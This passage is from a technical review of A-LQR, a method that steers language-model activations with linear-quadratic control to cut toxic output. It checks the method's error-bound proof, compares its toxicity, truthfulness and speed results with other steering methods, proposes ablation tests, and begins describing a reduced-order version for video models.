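The theorem assumes that the controller feeds back the whole deviation from the nominal trajectory, u_k = −K_kδz_k. Let w_k = r_k(δz_k) − ε_k stand for everything the linear model omits at layer k, namely the remainder and the residual of the averaged trajectory. The exact equation for the deviations then becomes

$$\delta z_{k+1} = \hat A_k\,\delta z_k + w_k, \qquad \hat A_k = A_k - K_k.$$

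The second step is to apply this equation repeatedly. After two layers,

$$\delta z_3 = \hat A_2 \hat A_1\,\delta z_1 + \hat A_2\,w_1 + w_2.$$

Each layer multiplies all the errors made so far by its closed-loop matrix Â_k and adds a new one. If Φ_{k,j} is the product Â_{k−1}⋯Â_j, or the identity when k = j, the general formula is

$$\delta z_k = \Phi_{k,1}\,\delta z_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \Phi_{k,i+1}\,w_i.$$

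Multiplying this by Â_k and adding w_k gives the same formula for k + 1, so the formula holds at every layer and is still exact.

The third step replaces vectors with their lengths. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and a matrix M stretches a vector by at most ‖M‖. Together with the quadratic limit on the remainder, this gives

$$\|\delta z_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta z_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{1}{2}L_i\|\delta z_i\|^2\right).$$

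The first term is what remains of the initial deviation, and the sum adds up what remains of the error from each layer. An intermediate line of the published theorem has r_i + ε_i where the recursion gives r_i − ε_i, but this sign error doesn't affect the final bound.

The proof assumes almost nothing about transformers and doesn't use optimal control, so it holds for any set of gains. LQR matters only because it should choose gains that make the products Φ small.

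The theorem also covers only one forward pass, so it doesn't bound how errors build up from one token to the next. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that one could extend the planning to later tokens by treating the random choice of each token as a disturbance.

### From the activation to the feature

A corollary turns the bound on the whole deviation into one on the shortfall:

$$|\alpha_k| \le |v_k^\top\Phi_{k,1}\,\delta z_1| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \|v_k^\top\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{1}{2}L_i\|\delta z_i\|^2\right).$$

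Multiplying by v_kᵀ keeps only the part of each earlier error that reaches the feature at layer k, so this bound can be much smaller than the one above. But the bound still contains the squared length of the whole deviation. If a prompt is far from the average in ways unrelated to toxicity, the bound on its toxicity feature is therefore looser.

The corollary's proof also assumes that the nominal trajectory already has the target feature strength at every layer. A-LQR's nominal trajectory is the average over the wanted prompts, whose strength generally differs from the setpoint by

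$$s_k = \beta^*_k - v_k^\top\bar z_k.$$

In the previous section's example, the wanted prompts had an average strength of 5 and λ = 1 gave a setpoint of 3, so s_k is −2. An activation exactly on the nominal trajectory would miss the setpoint by 2, but the corollary would give its error as zero. Adding |s_k| to the right-hand side corrects the formula, but then the bound can't fall below |s_k|.

One could instead shift the nominal trajectory along v_k until it meets the setpoint. However, the layers may not map one shifted activation to the next, which changes the residuals. One would also have to compute the Jacobians at the shifted activations, so each λ would need its own gains.

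### When the bound shrinks

The right-hand side contains earlier deviations, so to use the bound one has to work forward layer by layer. A simplified version shows what can happen. If every closed-loop matrix has a norm of at most a, every residual a length of at most e, and every layer the same L, then the deviation is never larger than b_k, where b₁ is its initial length and

$$b_{k+1} = a\,b_k + e + \tfrac{1}{2}L\,b_k^2.$$

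With a = 0.5, e = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the bound falls from an initial deviation of 5 to 4.25, then 3.53, and eventually settles near 1.13. From an initial deviation of 10, it rises to 10.5, then 11.3, and passes 1,000 by the tenth layer. Above a threshold of about 8.87, the bound grows because the quadratic term and the residual together add more than the feedback removes. When a is below 1, such a threshold exists only if 2Le is less than (1 − a)². If the curvature or residuals are larger than this allows, the bound grows from any starting point.

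Even when the bound shrinks, it doesn't go to zero, because the most recent layer's error hasn't been corrected yet and still counts in full.

The choice of costs affects a, though it doesn't settle it. If Q = qI and R = rI, and the final penalty is at least as large as Q, the algebra of the gain gives

$$\|A_k - K_k\| \le \frac{r}{q+r}\,\|A_k\|.$$

With q = r, the controller at least halves the largest factor by which the layer stretches any direction. This guarantees contraction only if that factor is below 2 without control. Raising q relaxes this condition but also makes the steering stronger.

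The theorem gives no useful information about a run if the bound grows, if it exceeds the size of the activation, or if the deviation leaves the neighbourhood in which the quadratic limit holds. The controller may still work when the bound grows, because the real errors may cancel or stay far below their limits. Even a tight bound would apply only to activations and would not give the probability that the resulting text is toxic.

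### What the rollout test shows

Skifstad and colleagues checked the bound in real models by using LQR to make randomly chosen prompts follow sampled nominal trajectories. For L_i, they used the largest value of 2‖r_i‖/‖δz_i‖² observed at each layer in such runs. In the ten rollouts they plotted for Gemma-2-2B, the measured error stayed below the bound at every layer. They report the same for ten rollouts on each of two other models.

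That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of L_i guarantees that the quadratic limit holds for every rollout used to estimate it. The rest of the proof is exact algebra and the triangle inequality, so the bound can fail for those rollouts only if the code has a mistake. Plotting them checks the calculation and shows how loose the bound is, but it doesn't test whether L_i is large enough for a new prompt. Skifstad and colleagues don't specify whether the plotted rollouts are separate from the ones they used to estimate L_i.

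If L_i is the largest value measured at a layer over N independent prompts, a new prompt from the same population has a 1/(N + 1) chance of exceeding it. With N = 10, that is about 9% per layer. Over the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the chance of exceeding at least one L_i would be about 92% if the layers were independent. They surely aren't, so the true figure lies between 9% and 92%. Exceeding one L_i needn't break the overall bound, which usually has slack, but the bound is then no longer proven. Skifstad and colleagues mention statistical methods for a probabilistic overestimate of L_i, which would be a better basis for a guarantee than the plain maximum.

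Even this probability doesn't apply to prompts of a different kind. They also ran the test on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B with Japanese prompts that had to follow the trajectory of a code prompt, and with adversarial, jailbreak-style prompts. The linearisation errors grew and the bound became looser, but the measured tracking remained stable, so feedback apparently coped with a less accurate model of the layers. The result is less encouraging for the bound, because an L_i estimated on ordinary prompts may be too small for the inputs that a safety method needs to handle.

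Two choices of scale also make the plots hard to interpret. Skifstad and colleagues measure length with a weighted norm derived from the closed-loop matrices, in which some directions count more than others, so a small weighted error could be a large error in feature strength. They then divide both the error and the bound by the average size of the activations at each layer. If activations grow with depth, as they usually do in such models, the curves can fall while the error stays the same. Plotting the raw shortfall |α_k| next to these curves would show whether the error in feature strength is small and whether it shrinks with depth.

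The test also differs from A-LQR in practical use. It linearises around each sampled trajectory, whereas A-LQR uses one set of Jacobians from averaged activations. If each sampled trajectory is a real run of the model, the residual ε_k is zero. The rollouts are also described as feeding back the whole deviation, which the theorem assumes.

### The deployed controller feeds back one number

The comparison in this part isn't in Skifstad and colleagues' paper, but it takes only a substitution. The deployed law is u_k = α_kK_kv_k, and the shortfall equals s_k − v_kᵀδz_k. Putting this into the exact equation for the deviations gives

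$$\delta z_{k+1} = \left(A_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top\right)\delta z_k + s_k K_k v_k + w_k.$$

The theorem has A_k − K_k in place of the bracket and no constant term s_kK_kv_k. Unrolling the new equation in the same way gives a bound of the same form, so the method of proof still works. But the new bracket contracts far less, because K_kv_kv_kᵀ maps every deviation perpendicular to v_k to zero, and such a deviation passes through the layer as if there were no controller.

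The two-step example from the previous section makes the difference visible. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \tfrac{1}{2}A, \qquad v = (0, 1).$$

The two closed-loop matrices are

$$A - K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A - Kvv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of the first matrix are 0.5, so repeated multiplication shrinks every deviation towards zero. The second matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and an error in the first number never shrinks. The table shows how a deviation of (1, 1) changes through identical layers, leaving out the constant push and the errors w_k.

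| Layers passed | Whole-state feedback | Feature feedback only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.5) | (1.25, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | (1.375, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0.31, 0.125) | (1.44, 0.125) |

The feature error, which is the error in the second number, shrinks equally fast under whole-state feedback and feature feedback. The other error goes to zero under whole-state feedback but to 1.5 under feature feedback.

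In this example the leftover error doesn't affect the feature, because the first number doesn't feed into the second. If instead half of the first number were added to the second at each layer, the leftover error would affect the feature. With a starting deviation of (1, 0), feature feedback would halve the feature error at each layer, but the unmeasured error would add 0.5 each time, so the feature error would rise to 0.5, then 0.75, and settle at 1. Whole-state feedback with K = ½A would bring both errors to zero.

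A real model has far more unmeasured directions. Over a whole stack, the controller never corrects a small initial deviation if it is perpendicular to v_k each time the controller measures it. This imposes one linear condition per steered layer, so in Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,064 dimensions of initial deviations go uncorrected under the linear model. At a single layer, the correction has rank one, so the norm of A_k − K_kv_kv_kᵀ is at least the second-largest singular value of A_k. If a layer stretches two or more independent directions, no gain makes this matrix contract in the ordinary norm.

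Leaving those directions alone is mostly sensible, because they carry what distinguishes one prompt from another, such as its topic and the word that should come next. Whole-state feedback would pull activations towards the harmless average along these directions too. With a very large Q, K_k approaches A_k and every prompt would end up close to the same activation. So one can't close the gap simply by deploying the controller in the theorem. But leaving these directions alone means that the deviation from the average stays large at every layer, and so does the quadratic term in the bound.

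The later work on video models also leaves a gap between the theorem and the controller. The theorem in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* again assumes feedback on the whole state, here a compressed version of the activation, but the paper's controller feeds back only one number. The theorem adds terms for what the compression discards, but none for the compressed directions left out of the feedback. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Skifstad and colleagues still claim "formal guarantees on steering performance".

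### Checking the controller that actually runs

Since only the feature has to reach its target, a useful guarantee could follow the shortfall alone. Let y_k be the part of the deviation perpendicular to v_k. The equation for the deployed controller then gives

$$\alpha_{k+1} = g_k\,\alpha_k - v_{k+1}^\top A_k y_k + \left(s_{k+1} - s_k\,v_{k+1}^\top A_k v_k\right) - v_{k+1}^\top w_k,$$

where g_k = v_{k+1}ᵀ(A_k − K_k)v_k. The first term is the old shortfall after the correction, and feedback works well if |g_k| is clearly below 1. The second is the leak from unmeasured directions into the next layer's feature. The third arises when the setpoint moves away from what the layer would carry there by itself, and the fourth contains the errors of the linear model.

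For a y_k of length 1, the leak is at most the length of the part of A_kᵀv_{k+1} perpendicular to v_k. One backward pass of automatic differentiation through the layer computes A_kᵀv_{k+1}. Even a small maximum can matter because prompts differ so much from their average. If the maximum is 0.05 and y_k has length 50, the leak can change the feature strength by up to 2.5 at a single layer.

If the leak is large, the controller could use more of the activation, which it can already read in full. The feature-only cost matrices from the previous section do this without pulling everything else towards the average. In the example with the reversed leak, suppose each correction removes 90% of the error it acts on. One-number feedback still leaves a feature error of about 0.56, because it corrects each leak only after it appears in the measurement. Feature-only costs, with the same 90% applied to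 the predicted feature error, leave about 0.06. This works only if the predicted leak is accurate, so the controller depends more heavily on the Jacobian.

One can also test the deployed controller without any bound by running it on prompts not used to compute the gains and recording the largest |α_k|/μ_k over the layers for each prompt. With 59 independent prompts, the largest of the 59 values exceeds the 95th percentile of the population with 95% confidence. This test needs no Jacobians beyond those already in the gains, no estimate of L and no assumption about the remainder. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test, so Japanese or adversarial inputs need their own sample. Also recording the leak term v_{k+1}ᵀA_ky_k would help show whether a large shortfall comes from the unmeasured directions.

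## Comparing with controllers that use no Jacobian

Because the theorem doesn't cover the controller that A-LQR runs, the main evidence for the method is how steered models behave. Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with six existing methods and one of their own. A-LQR had the lowest or tied-lowest share of toxic outputs on seven of eight models and the highest truthfulness score on six of seven. But the other methods differ from A-LQR in more than whether they use Jacobians, so these results don't establish that the Jacobians are the reason A-LQR did better.

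### The rival methods

Activation Addition (ActAdd) is open-loop steering with a difference of means. Mean-AcT does the same, but computes each layer's vector after steering the earlier layers. Linear-AcT replaces the fixed vector with an affine map (a scaling and a shift), fitted so that activations from unwanted prompts match the distribution of those from wanted prompts. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) trains a classifier on activations and moves them perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

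PID-AcT borrows the most common controller in industry, which adds up three responses to an error: one to its present size (proportional), one to its running total (integral) and one to its latest change (derivative). Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compute the steering vector at layer k as

$$u_k = k_P\,r_k + k_I\sum_{j<k} r_j + k_D\,(r_k - r_{k-1}),$$

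where r_k is the difference between the average activations of two training sets. They show that ActAdd and Mean-AcT use only the first term. They also prove that this kind of control leaves a lasting error when something keeps disturbing the system. The integral term removes that error, at the price of overshooting, and the derivative term dampens the overshoot.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their design as closed-loop, whereas Skifstad and colleagues call it effectively open-loop. Each description is partly right. Feedback acts on the training averages while the vectors are being computed, but afterwards every prompt receives the same vectors, however far its own activations are from the target.

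ODESteer moves the activation along the path of a differential equation. It reacts to the current activation but doesn't predict how later layers will alter the change.

Skifstad and colleagues built S-PID themselves to compare with A-LQR. It applies the three PID terms to the shortfall α_k measured on the current prompt, and it uses the same setpoints as A-LQR. It is the most informative comparison because it has live feedback but no Jacobians.

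### Toxicity

For the toxicity test, Skifstad and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts by up to 100 tokens, and a classifier labelled the continuations as toxic or not. They ran this five times per method. To check for side effects, they measured the text's Dist-n, its perplexity under another model (Mistral 7B), and the model's accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Toxic outputs, unsteered | Toxic outputs, A-LQR | Reduction | Toxic outputs, S-PID | Perplexity: unsteered / A-LQR / S-PID |
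|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% | 0.04% | 110× | 0.04% | 8.89 / 11.88 / 191.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.18% | 23× | 0.80% | 8.95 / 12.26 / 11.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.12% | 28× | 0.66% | 8.96 / 22.35 / 375.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.12% | 43× | 0.66% | 6.74 / 8.35 / 8.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% | 0.14% | 30× | 0.20% | 8.32 / 9.91 / 8.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.12% | 27× | 0.60% | 8.30 / 9.01 / 8.17 |
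| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.22% | 17× | 0.28% | 8.61 / 8.83 / 8.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 1.12% | 5× | 2.32% | 7.65 / 7.89 / 6.66 |

Skifstad and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction of about 30 times to over 50 times. Dividing the figures in their tables gives a much wider range, from 5 to 110 times. Two models fall within their stated range and two just below it. The reduction was smallest on the largest model, where S-PID and Linear-AcT also did poorly, with reductions of about 2.4 and 2.3 times.

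The ratios are also imprecise because they depend on very few texts. A-LQR's 0.12% on Llama-3-8B is 6 toxic texts out of 5,000. If the texts were independent, a count of 6 would be compatible with a true average between about 2 and 13, so the reduction could be as small as 20 times or as large as 120. A-LQR's lead over S-PID on that model is still clear, at 6 toxic texts against 33. The counts are closer on Gemma-2-9B (7 against 10) and Qwen-2.5-32B (11 against 14), and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

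Some side effects were small. Dist-2 stayed within 0.04 of its unsteered value on all eight models, and MMLU within 1.3 points on the seven models with up to 32 billion parameters. ActAdd lowered MMLU far more on Gemma-2-2B, from 54.5 to 35.8.

The method does less well on perplexity. Skifstad and colleagues call the increases minimal, which is fair for the two largest models, where they are about 3%. But perplexity rose by 37% on Gemma-2-2B, more than with any other method, and to two and a half times its unsteered value on Qwen-2.5-3B. Mean-AcT left more toxic text on Gemma-2-2B (0.50%), but its perplexity was slightly below that of the unsteered model.

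The two very high perplexities for S-PID probably reflect poor tuning. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method on toxicity and Dist-n, and kept perplexity and MMLU as "blind" checks. Dist-n detects repetition, but a string of random words scores very well on it. On Qwen-2.5-3B, S-PID reached a Dist-2 of 0.84, well above the unsteered model's 0.67, while its text had a perplexity of 376. A weaker setting would probably have left the text more toxic but readable. The captions of the toxicity tables describe a different tuning rule, under which perplexity had to stay within an acceptable margin of the base model's, but these two settings can't have met it.

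PID-AcT may have had a similar problem. On Qwen-2.5-14B, it left 3.52% of outputs toxic, slightly more than no steering, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report consistent improvements with their method on Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The two groups' set-ups may differ, but PID-AcT may simply have been run at a bad setting in the test where it didn't reduce toxicity.

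S-PID produced nonsense on two models. On the other six, A-LQR produced less toxic text than S-PID, but its perplexity was higher on five of them. The same pattern would also be expected if A-LQR were just steering more strongly.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Skifstad and colleagues had the models give open-ended answers, and two fine-tuned language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving noncommittal answers.

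| Model | Unsteered | ODESteer | S-PID | A-LQR | MMLU: unsteered / A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.64 | 63.50 | 58.26 | 67.81 | 51.94 / 48.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.22 | 62.36 | 62.99 | 63.63 | 64.71 / 65.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.46 | 58.86 | 60.21 | 63.77 | 71.73 / 70.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.17 | 71.56 | 61.48 | 76.28 | 78.80 / 71.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.29 | not tested | 78.52 | 84.70 | 82.83 / 75.40 |

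A-LQR's gains are large, but so are those of the other two methods in the table. On Llama-3-8B, all three methods scored within 1.3 points of each other, about the same as the reported spread between runs. On Qwen-2.5-14B, ODESteer came within 5 points of A-LQR and lost less than 1 point on MMLU, while A-LQR lost 7. On Qwen-2.5-32B, A-LQR beat S-PID by 6 points on truthfulness but scored 4 points lower on MMLU.

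The losses on MMLU may mean that the steering does something other than make the model more truthful. TruthfulQA rewards rejecting the popular answer, so a model that had only become more contrarian would score higher there and lower on ordinary exam questions, where the popular answer is usually right. One could investigate this by looking at the MMLU questions that the model gets right without steering but wrong with it.

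Another weakness of the design is that the feature directions come from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while the test uses the free-answer version, which contains the same questions. Skifstad and colleagues don't mention holding any questions out. If they held none out, the steering vectors already contained information about the correct answers to the test questions. All the contrastive methods had this advantage, so it affects their ranking less than it affects the size of their gains.

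Some of the figures for the competing methods are also wrong. Linear-AcT and PID-AcT each have the same truthfulness figures for Gemma-2-2B as for Llama-3-8B, to the second decimal and including the margins of error. At least one entry in each pair must be a copying mistake. This doesn't affect A-LQR's scores, but it makes some of the comparisons with them unreliable.

### Comparing at equal text quality

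Increasing the strength of nearly any steering method removes more of the unwanted behaviour but also damages the text more. A table with one setting per method therefore confounds the quality of each method with the strength chosen for it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, and compare methods by increasing the strength from zero and plotting toxicity against loss of capability.

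Skifstad and colleagues publish a sweep over λ for A-LQR and S-PID that allows a similar comparison. They use only highly toxic prompts, on which the unsteered models produce toxic text 31% to 44% of the time, and they report Dist-n but not perplexity or MMLU.

At the same λ, S-PID almost always produces less toxic text than A-LQR. At λ = 2, however, its diversity (Dist) scores drop sharply on most models, while A-LQR keeps most of its diversity up to λ = 2.5. Skifstad and colleagues attribute this to A-LQR being designed to find the smallest intervention that gets near the setpoint, not to minimise toxicity. When the setpoint is modest, a PID controller can reach it without harming the text, so keeping the intervention small has no benefit, but optimal control should help when the setpoint is extreme.

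Equal λ isn't a fair basis for comparison, though. A-LQR leaves part of the shortfall uncorrected by design, whereas the integral term in S-PID keeps correcting until the shortfall is gone. On Gemma-2-9B, S-PID reduces toxicity to 3.7% at λ = 0.5, and A-LQR needs λ = 2 to reach 3.8%. Comparing settings with similar Dist-2 is more informative, so the next table does this with the strongest settings that still leave reasonably varied text.

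| Model | S-PID: toxic outputs (Dist-2) | A-LQR: toxic outputs (Dist-2) | Better on both, or tied on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0% (0.404) | 0.8% (0.481) | A-LQR |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% (0.580) | 1.0% (0.560) | S-PID |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.7% (0.581) | 2.0% (0.595) | A-LQR |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.7% (0.537) | 1.3% (0.550) | A-LQR |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0% (0.629) | 1.5% (0.563) | S-PID |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.0% (0.675) | 0.0% (0.755) | A-LQR |

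A-LQR does better on four models and S-PID on two, both Gemma models. The explanation about extreme targets fits Llama-3.2-1B, where S-PID is ahead at a toxicity of about 7% (Dist-2 of 0.603, against 0.544 for A-LQR) and A-LQR is ahead near 1%. It doesn't fit the Gemma models, where S-PID is still ahead at extreme targets.

Even this comparison is imprecise, because texts with the same Dist-2 can differ in quality. On Gemma-2-9B at λ = 0.5, S-PID's text has a Dist-2 of 0.865, compared with 0.655 without steering, and about twice the share of distinct words. That resembles the nonsense on Qwen-2.5-3B. As λ rises further, the text becomes more repetitive and Dist-2 falls past 0.629, so the text at that point may be worse than its Dist-2 would indicate. A-LQR's text on Qwen-2.5-14B also has more distinct words than the unsteered text at every λ in the sweep, so its Dist-2 may be misleading too.

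The sweep also lacks error margins. Several S-PID figures, such as 0.3%, 3.7% and 17.7%, match rounded percentages of 300 texts. If that was the sample size, 1.0% on Gemma-2-9B is three texts, and the difference from A-LQR's 1.5% could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 1.0% and 1.5% would require about 7,700 texts per controller.

### Why S-PID doesn't isolate the Jacobian

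Even if A-LQR is better than S-PID on most models, the Jacobians may not be the reason, because the two controllers also respond to errors differently.

A-LQR responds only to the present shortfall. S-PID also responds to the sum of earlier shortfalls, which makes it prone to overshooting. For example, suppose the layers pass a feature on unchanged, the starting shortfall is 1, the proportional gain is 0.5 and the integral gain is 0.2. Under the PID formula above, without the derivative term, the shortfall goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.05, −0.28 and −0.45. It reaches about −0.48 before it turns back, so the feature goes almost 50% further than intended. With the proportional term alone, the shortfall would halve at each layer. An overshoot like this could ruin the text at high λ, but dropping the integral term would prevent it without adding Jacobians.

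The comparison with the open-loop methods is even less specific, because A-LQR differs from them in using both live feedback and Jacobians. Adapting the steering strength to the input can achieve a lot by itself. DSAS, a method by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, does this without Jacobians. It uses a small classifier trained at each layer to estimate how much a token's activation resembles those from toxic text, and multiplies the steering strength by that estimate. If steering at earlier layers has already moved the activation away from the toxic examples, the estimate falls and later layers steer less, which is a simple kind of feedback.

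DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine cases when added to three existing methods on three models. Each method was compared at its best setting among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity was 13.7% with a fixed difference-of-means vector and 8.6% with the same vector plus DSAS. For LinEAS, a method related to Linear-AcT, adding DSAS reduced toxicity from 9.8% to 4.0%. The test prompts were different from those used for A-LQR, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the improvement is large enough that a good part of A-LQR's lead over open-loop methods could come from feedback alone.

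### The missing test

An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest alone, would directly test what the Jacobians contribute. One would replace each A_k in the recursion with another matrix, recompute the gains, retune the costs and λ, and compare the results with those of A-LQR over the whole range of strengths. The choice of replacement matrix determines what the comparison tests.

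| Replacement for the layer's Jacobian A_k | What a tie with A-LQR would suggest |
|---|---|
| The identity matrix | Feedback and setpoints are enough, and the Jacobians add nothing measurable |
| The Jacobian of another layer | A typical layer's Jacobian is enough, and the controller doesn't need the right one |
| The identity plus a random matrix as large as A_k − I | The detailed content of the Jacobians doesn't matter |
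| A matrix that sends v_k to (μ_{k+1}/μ_k)v_{k+1} and is otherwise the identity | Average activations already contain the useful information |

The first replacement is the most important and the easiest to run. When the cost matrices are multiples of the identity, it reduces A-LQR to proportional feedback along v_k with a nearly constant gain. Someone with S-PID code could approximate this feedback by setting the integral and derivative gains to zero and trying a range of proportional gains.

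Beating a controller that uses random matrices in place of the Jacobians is much weaker evidence for A-LQR than beating one that uses the identity. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a purely random matrix sends v_k in a direction almost perpendicular to v_k. The controller would then barely move the feature, and we would learn nothing about A-LQR's Jacobians from the comparison. Randomizing only the part of the Jacobian outside the identity helps, but in early layers, where that part has most of the norm, the controller would still push largely in irrelevant directions.

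Each version needs retuning because the gain is proportional to A_k. If another layer's Jacobian stretches v_k twice as much, the controller's intervention will be about twice as strong, and it could perform worse for that reason alone. Each version should get the same number of trial settings. The final comparison should use prompts that weren't used for tuning and include perplexity, since nonsense can score well on Dist-n.

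If the Jacobians do help, testing two hybrid controllers would show whether the direction or the length of K_kv_k is responsible. One would keep A-LQR's length at each layer but push along v_k, and the other would keep A-LQR's direction but use the same length at every layer. If the first does as well as A-LQR, the benefit comes from how the length varies across layers, and one could probably find good lengths by tuning.

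The April 2026 preprint by Skifstad and colleagues includes none of these tests, and the abstract of their ICML version doesn't mention any. In that abstract, they still claim that A-LQR surpasses baseline methods, but they no longer call the results state-of-the-art. Later work doesn't settle the question either. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) compares LQR steering of robot models with ActAdd, which again lacks both feedback and Jacobians. Ayyub and Strand avoid that problem because none of their methods uses feedback, but they tested Jacobians only for choosing a steering direction.

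### Whether the Jacobian pushes off the concept's axis

If the Jacobians do change the outcome, they could make it worse. A-LQR pushes along K_kv_k, which generally has a component perpendicular to the feature direction, and recent work suggests that such components can damage the text.

Gao (2026), in the talk *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, reports experiments with 100 concepts, two models (Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B) and several steering methods. Gao describes a cylinder around each prompt's activation. Its axis is the main direction along which the text changes towards the concept, and the plane perpendicular to the axis contains directions that mix in other concepts. The paper behind the talk, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), predicts that a push within this plane strongly promotes the target concept when the target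 contributes more to the push than all other concepts combined. In other parts of the plane, the concept emerges more slowly.

When Gao and co-workers made the perpendicular part of the push larger, the target concept appeared sooner, but the text also broke down sooner. Pushing along the axis alone gave the most stable text. A-LQR's results on Gemma-2-2B look similar, with very little toxicity and the highest perplexity of any method. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model and stronger steering would also produce low toxicity with high perplexity.

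It's also unclear which controller is further off the axis. A-LQR adds its vector to the output of layer k, where the relevant feature direction is v_{k+1}, not v_k. If the shared linear model holds and A_kv_k points along v_{k+1}, multiplying by the Jacobian keeps the push on the axis, and a controller that pushed along v_k would be slightly off it. If either condition fails, A-LQR's push is off the axis. The axis in the cylinder picture is also specific to one prompt, while v_k is averaged over many, so even a push along the average direction can be off the axis for a particular prompt.

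The cosine between K_kv_k and v_{k+1} would help to settle this, and it is quick to compute once the gains are known. If perplexity rises fastest in the models where this cosine is lowest, the perpendicular part is a likely cause. The hybrid controller that keeps A-LQR's lengths but pushes along v_{k+1} would then be a natural improvement.

### Running costs

Skifstad and colleagues measured generation speed on a consumer graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, with one-word prompts and outputs of up to 100 tokens.

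| Tokens per second | Unsteered | ActAdd | ODESteer | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95.0 | 96.0 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.3 | 47.6 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.9 | 31.9 | 28.2 | 24.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.5 | 31.6 | 27.4 | 22.7 | 21.5 |

A-LQR slows these models by 23% to 32%. Skifstad and colleagues report that this adds less than a second per 100 tokens on all models, but their figures for Qwen-2.5-14B imply an increase from 3.2 to 4.6 seconds.

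The paper attributes the slowdown to the matrix multiplications at every layer, but these can't be the main cause if S-PID, which needs no gain matrices, runs at about the same speed. The cause is more likely the code that interrupts the model at each layer to read and change the activation. Replacing the gain matrices with stored vectors K_kv_k would therefore probably save little time without also making that code more efficient.

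The larger drawback is memory use. Computing the Jacobians directly takes 13 GB for Qwen-2.5-14B, on top of 26 GB for the model itself. A slower method, which builds the Jacobian from separate Jacobian-vector products, needs 4 GB on top of 13.6 GB for the model and fits on the RTX 4090. Skifstad and colleagues say this method typically adds about 30% to the model's own memory use. That holds for the 14B and 32B Qwen models, but for Llama-3.1-70B the figure is about 70% (28 GB against the model's 41 GB), and they used an H200, a data-centre card.

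During generation, only the gains have to stay in memory. They take 4.7 GB for Qwen-2.5-14B and 6.2 GB for Qwen-2.5-32B, or 27% and 22% of the memory for the model. Storing the vectors instead would avoid almost all of this memory use, so keeping the full matrices is mainly useful for adding new concepts without recomputing anything.

The published compute figures don't include tuning. A-LQR has two cost ratios and λ to set, S-PID has three gains and λ, and ActAdd has a single strength. Testing each setting requires generating and scoring a new batch of text, so for a model that fits on one GPU, tuning could easily take longer than computing the Jacobians.

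## Using a smaller space for video and robot models

A-LQR can use full Jacobians because it steers only the last token, whose activation has a few thousand numbers. This doesn't work for video models, which produce all frames together by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of several passes through the network. Every patch of every frame has its own activation vector and can attend to the others, so the state has to include all of them.

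In Wan 2.1-14B, an open video model with 14 billion parameters, a clip of 41 frames becomes 17,160 tokens of 5,120 numbers each, or 87,859,200 numbers per layer. Storing a single Jacobian in single precision would take over 30 petabytes, and a controller for four denoising passes through 40 layers needs 159 of them.

Jihoon Hong and four co-workers, including Skifstad and Chou from the A-LQR team, introduced Latent Activation LQR (LA-LQR) in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (June 2026). LA-LQR solves the control problem in 64 dimensions.

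### Building the small space

Hong and colleagues start with 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a description of "a single red vase" and the same text without "red". They run both prompts in each pair and subtract one set of activations from the other at every layer and pass. They divide the layers into three groups. For each group and pass, they compute the 64 perpendicular directions that capture most of the differences, using a randomised singular value decomposition that avoids forming a huge matrix.

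Let P_s be the matrix with these directions as its rows, where s counts through all layers of all passes. The compressed state is c_s = P_sz_s, and its Jacobian is

$$\tilde A_s = P_{s+1} A_s P_s^\top.$$

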